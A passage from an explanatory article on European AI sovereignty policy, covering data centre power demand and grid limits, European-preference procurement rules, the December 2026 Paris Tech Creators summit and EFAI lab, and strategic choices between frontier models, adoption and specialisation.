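The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said in June that EU data centres used as much electricity in 2024 as nearly 20 million households, and that the Commission expects their demand to more than double by 2030. Meeting the longer-term goal of 65 gigawatts would take much more electricity. If the extra 53 gigawatts ran at 60% of capacity on average, they would use about 280 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of the EU's current electricity use. As Jørgensen noted, Europe is also trying to electrify the rest of its economy, so data centres will compete for power with heat pumps, electric cars and steelworks.

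Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thinks deregulation cannot solve this. In a speech in Dublin in June, he said Europe has "structural energy constraints" and lacks the infrastructure to power data centres that authorities have already approved, Bracy reported in *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session* (2026). If he is right, the faster permits in the Commission's plans would help less than their supporters hope, because some developers would just join the queue for a grid connection sooner.

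Permits for the grid may matter more. A high-voltage line can take ten years or longer to complete, and much of that time goes on planning, consultation and court cases. A larger budget for the grid operator doesn't make courts hear appeals faster, and it doesn't immediately produce more transformers or trained electricians.

If the €525 million of chips in the €1 billion data centre arrived a year before the power did, the owner would lose a fifth of their useful life, worth about €105 million. A careful owner would order the chips later, so a slow grid would more likely lead investors to keep their money or spend it in another country. Part of the €500 billion could then be available without projects in Europe ready to use it.

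Developers have some ways to shorten or avoid the wait for a grid connection. An operator could agree to use less power at peak times, which may let the grid company connect it sooner. This would suit a company training a model, because training can pause for a few hours, but not a hospital that needs its scans read. Jørgensen wants public authorities, data centre operators and energy companies to make agreements on flexible power use, clean energy supply and grid connections. Developers could also build their own gas power stations, but Europe imports most of its gas, and the United States is its largest supplier of liquefied gas. Running data centres on American gas would make Europe rely more on the United States for energy, even if it relied less on American technology.

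In Ireland, access to the electricity grid has limited data centre construction even though investors had the money and wanted to build. Data centres already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and for several years the grid operator has made it very difficult to connect new ones around Dublin.

### Should public buyers prefer European suppliers?

After the Dublin meeting, Macron called on Europe to give its AI contracts to European technology companies. He argued that Europe should give its companies their first big orders if it wants them to grow at home, trend reported.

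The argument has some merit. A start-up with a five-year ministry contract can raise private money more easily because it can show investors a steady income. The ministry needs the service anyway, so the order costs taxpayers only the difference between the European price and the best foreign one, while a grant of the same size would cost them the full amount. American technology companies also benefited from early military and government orders.

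The difference in price can still be large. If European preference applied to €10 billion of contracts a year and European suppliers charged 20% more, public bodies would pay an extra €2 billion a year. None of this would appear in the EU budget, which may be part of the appeal for the Dutch government. It wants a smaller EU budget, but on 2 September it agreed with France to support European content requirements in public purchasing and public aid for digital technology. *Europe will bridge the tech gap* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the two governments' joint text, calls for these requirements to be "targeted and proportionate" and for strong protection of sensitive cloud data against the laws of other countries.

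The Commission's June package takes a middle position. It would introduce a four-level framework for the public sector, in which cloud and AI providers could show how sovereign their services are. The criteria include where the infrastructure is, who controls the software supply chain and how good the cybersecurity is. A city could ask for a low level for its swimming-pool bookings and a high one for its police records.

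Under the stricter rule that The National reported, suppliers of critical public contracts would have to use software and hardware made in the EU. This would be difficult to apply to AI. No European factory makes the advanced chips, so no company could currently offer an AI data centre that fully complies. Parliament and the Council will have to allow exceptions for chips or limit the rule to equipment that Europe can make.

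Ireland's AI minister, Niamh Smyth, said in 2025 that Ireland and Europe can shape their digital future on their own terms while staying open to the "trusted partners" who have been part of their success for decades, according to NewsIreland.EU. Ireland has an obvious interest in openness because of the jobs it brings, but there are other good reasons for it. A hospital that has to buy a worse system may treat its patients less well, and a protected supplier has less reason to improve. European companies also export software and machines, so they would suffer if other countries copied the rule.

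Trade law also limits what the EU can do. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, the EU has opened many public contracts to suppliers from the United States, Japan, Canada and other countries. The agreement has an exception for essential security interests, which is easier to invoke for a defence ministry's cloud than for a school's.

The Commission promises to keep most of the market open to "like-minded partners", as Bracy reported. The effect of the rules depends mostly on whether the United States counts as one. If it does, the rules may change very little, because the five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American. Excluding it could start a trade dispute with the country that supplies Europe's AI chips. A workable compromise would apply the strict requirements only where a sudden cut-off of service would do serious harm, such as in hospitals,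 power grids and defence.

### The Paris meeting

On 2 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a summit of technology companies at the Élysée, the French president's office (Élysée, *Sommet des Tech Creators*, 2026). The summit grew out of an alliance of large European companies. In a joint article in May (Ericsson, *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*), the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens called Europe's loss of competitiveness a crisis "largely of our own making".

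Eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, pledged at a summit in Paris to speed up AI development in Europe. Their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). That would be about 0.8% of the EU's GDP if it were all additional output, but some of it would probably replace what the same companies earn today. The summit's joint appeal, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), sets out conditions for success alongside the industrial projects.

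The most concrete result was a plan for a research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission, which combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The difference may be the value of the public computing time.

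EFAI is meant to work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. Its private funding is €160 million a year, while the leading American developers spend billions. It is unlikely to match them by training ever larger models, but it could find cheaper ways to train good ones, or keep researchers in Europe who would otherwise leave for California. It would also reduce dependence more if it published its models for European companies to run themselves.

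The initiative also bypasses the EU budget. Seven governments set it up the week after all 27 EU leaders failed to agree on the budget, and they did not need a unanimous vote.

### Frontier models, adoption or specialisation?

The €500 billion is not enough to do everything well, and supporters of the spending disagree about what should come first.

One group wants Europe to keep competing to develop frontier models. The French and Dutch governments want to "double down" on developing them and securing access to them. The Tony Blair Institute wants Europe to match its global peers in AI investment. The June export controls are the best argument for this view, because they applied to the most advanced models but not to older ones. If frontier models become much better than the rest at finding security flaws or designing drugs, a country without access to them could fall behind in defence and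 science as well as software.

The think tank interface reasonably replies that Europe has few developers who could use so much computing capacity. A European frontier model would also need customers. If it were slightly worse than an American model and cost the same, most companies would choose the American one in normal years. The European developer would then need subsidies to survive until the emergency for which Europe wanted the model.

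Others, such as the Commission's envoy, Snabe, would put adoption first. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the Commission's AI Office, gave healthcare as an example. She wants hospitals to adopt AI in ways that improve treatment, not simply to "buy AI", according to Bracy. This would bring benefits soonest, and it doesn't require Europe to catch up with anybody.

But adoption can make Europe more dependent. If 37% of companies use AI today and 70% do in five years, mostly through American models, a cut-off would affect almost twice as many companies. A fairly cheap remedy is for companies to build systems that let them switch models, and to test a second model regularly. Public bodies could make this a condition of their grants and contracts. It would cost far less than developing a frontier model, and it would have protected a company in June.

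RAND Europe and the group around Aghion and Vestager favour a third approach, in which Europe specialises in a few layers that other countries need and uses them to bargain for access to the rest. The French and Dutch governments also want frontier models, but they agree that Europe must "remain indispensable" in AI and computing. They point to lithography machines and AI built into products, and think Europe could lead in quantum technology and photonics, which uses light to carry and process data.

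Specialisation makes economic sense, since no country makes every part of the AI supply chain and even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but it offers less protection against a cut-off than it appears to. If ASML stopped delivering machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have for years, although the lack of its engineers and spare parts would soon cause problems. If American companies stopped providing cloud services and models, European offices would be affected the same day, so in a dispute Europe would come under pressure long before the United States did.

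Europe could narrow that difference in timing without leading in frontier models. It would need good models that it can run itself and enough computing capacity under European control to keep essential services working. At €40 billion per gigawatt, two gigawatts of AI capacity reserved for this would cost €80 billion, less than a sixth of the €500 billion. Hospitals and power companies could then keep operating for several years after a cut-off, which would give Europe's negotiators time to use ASML as leverage.
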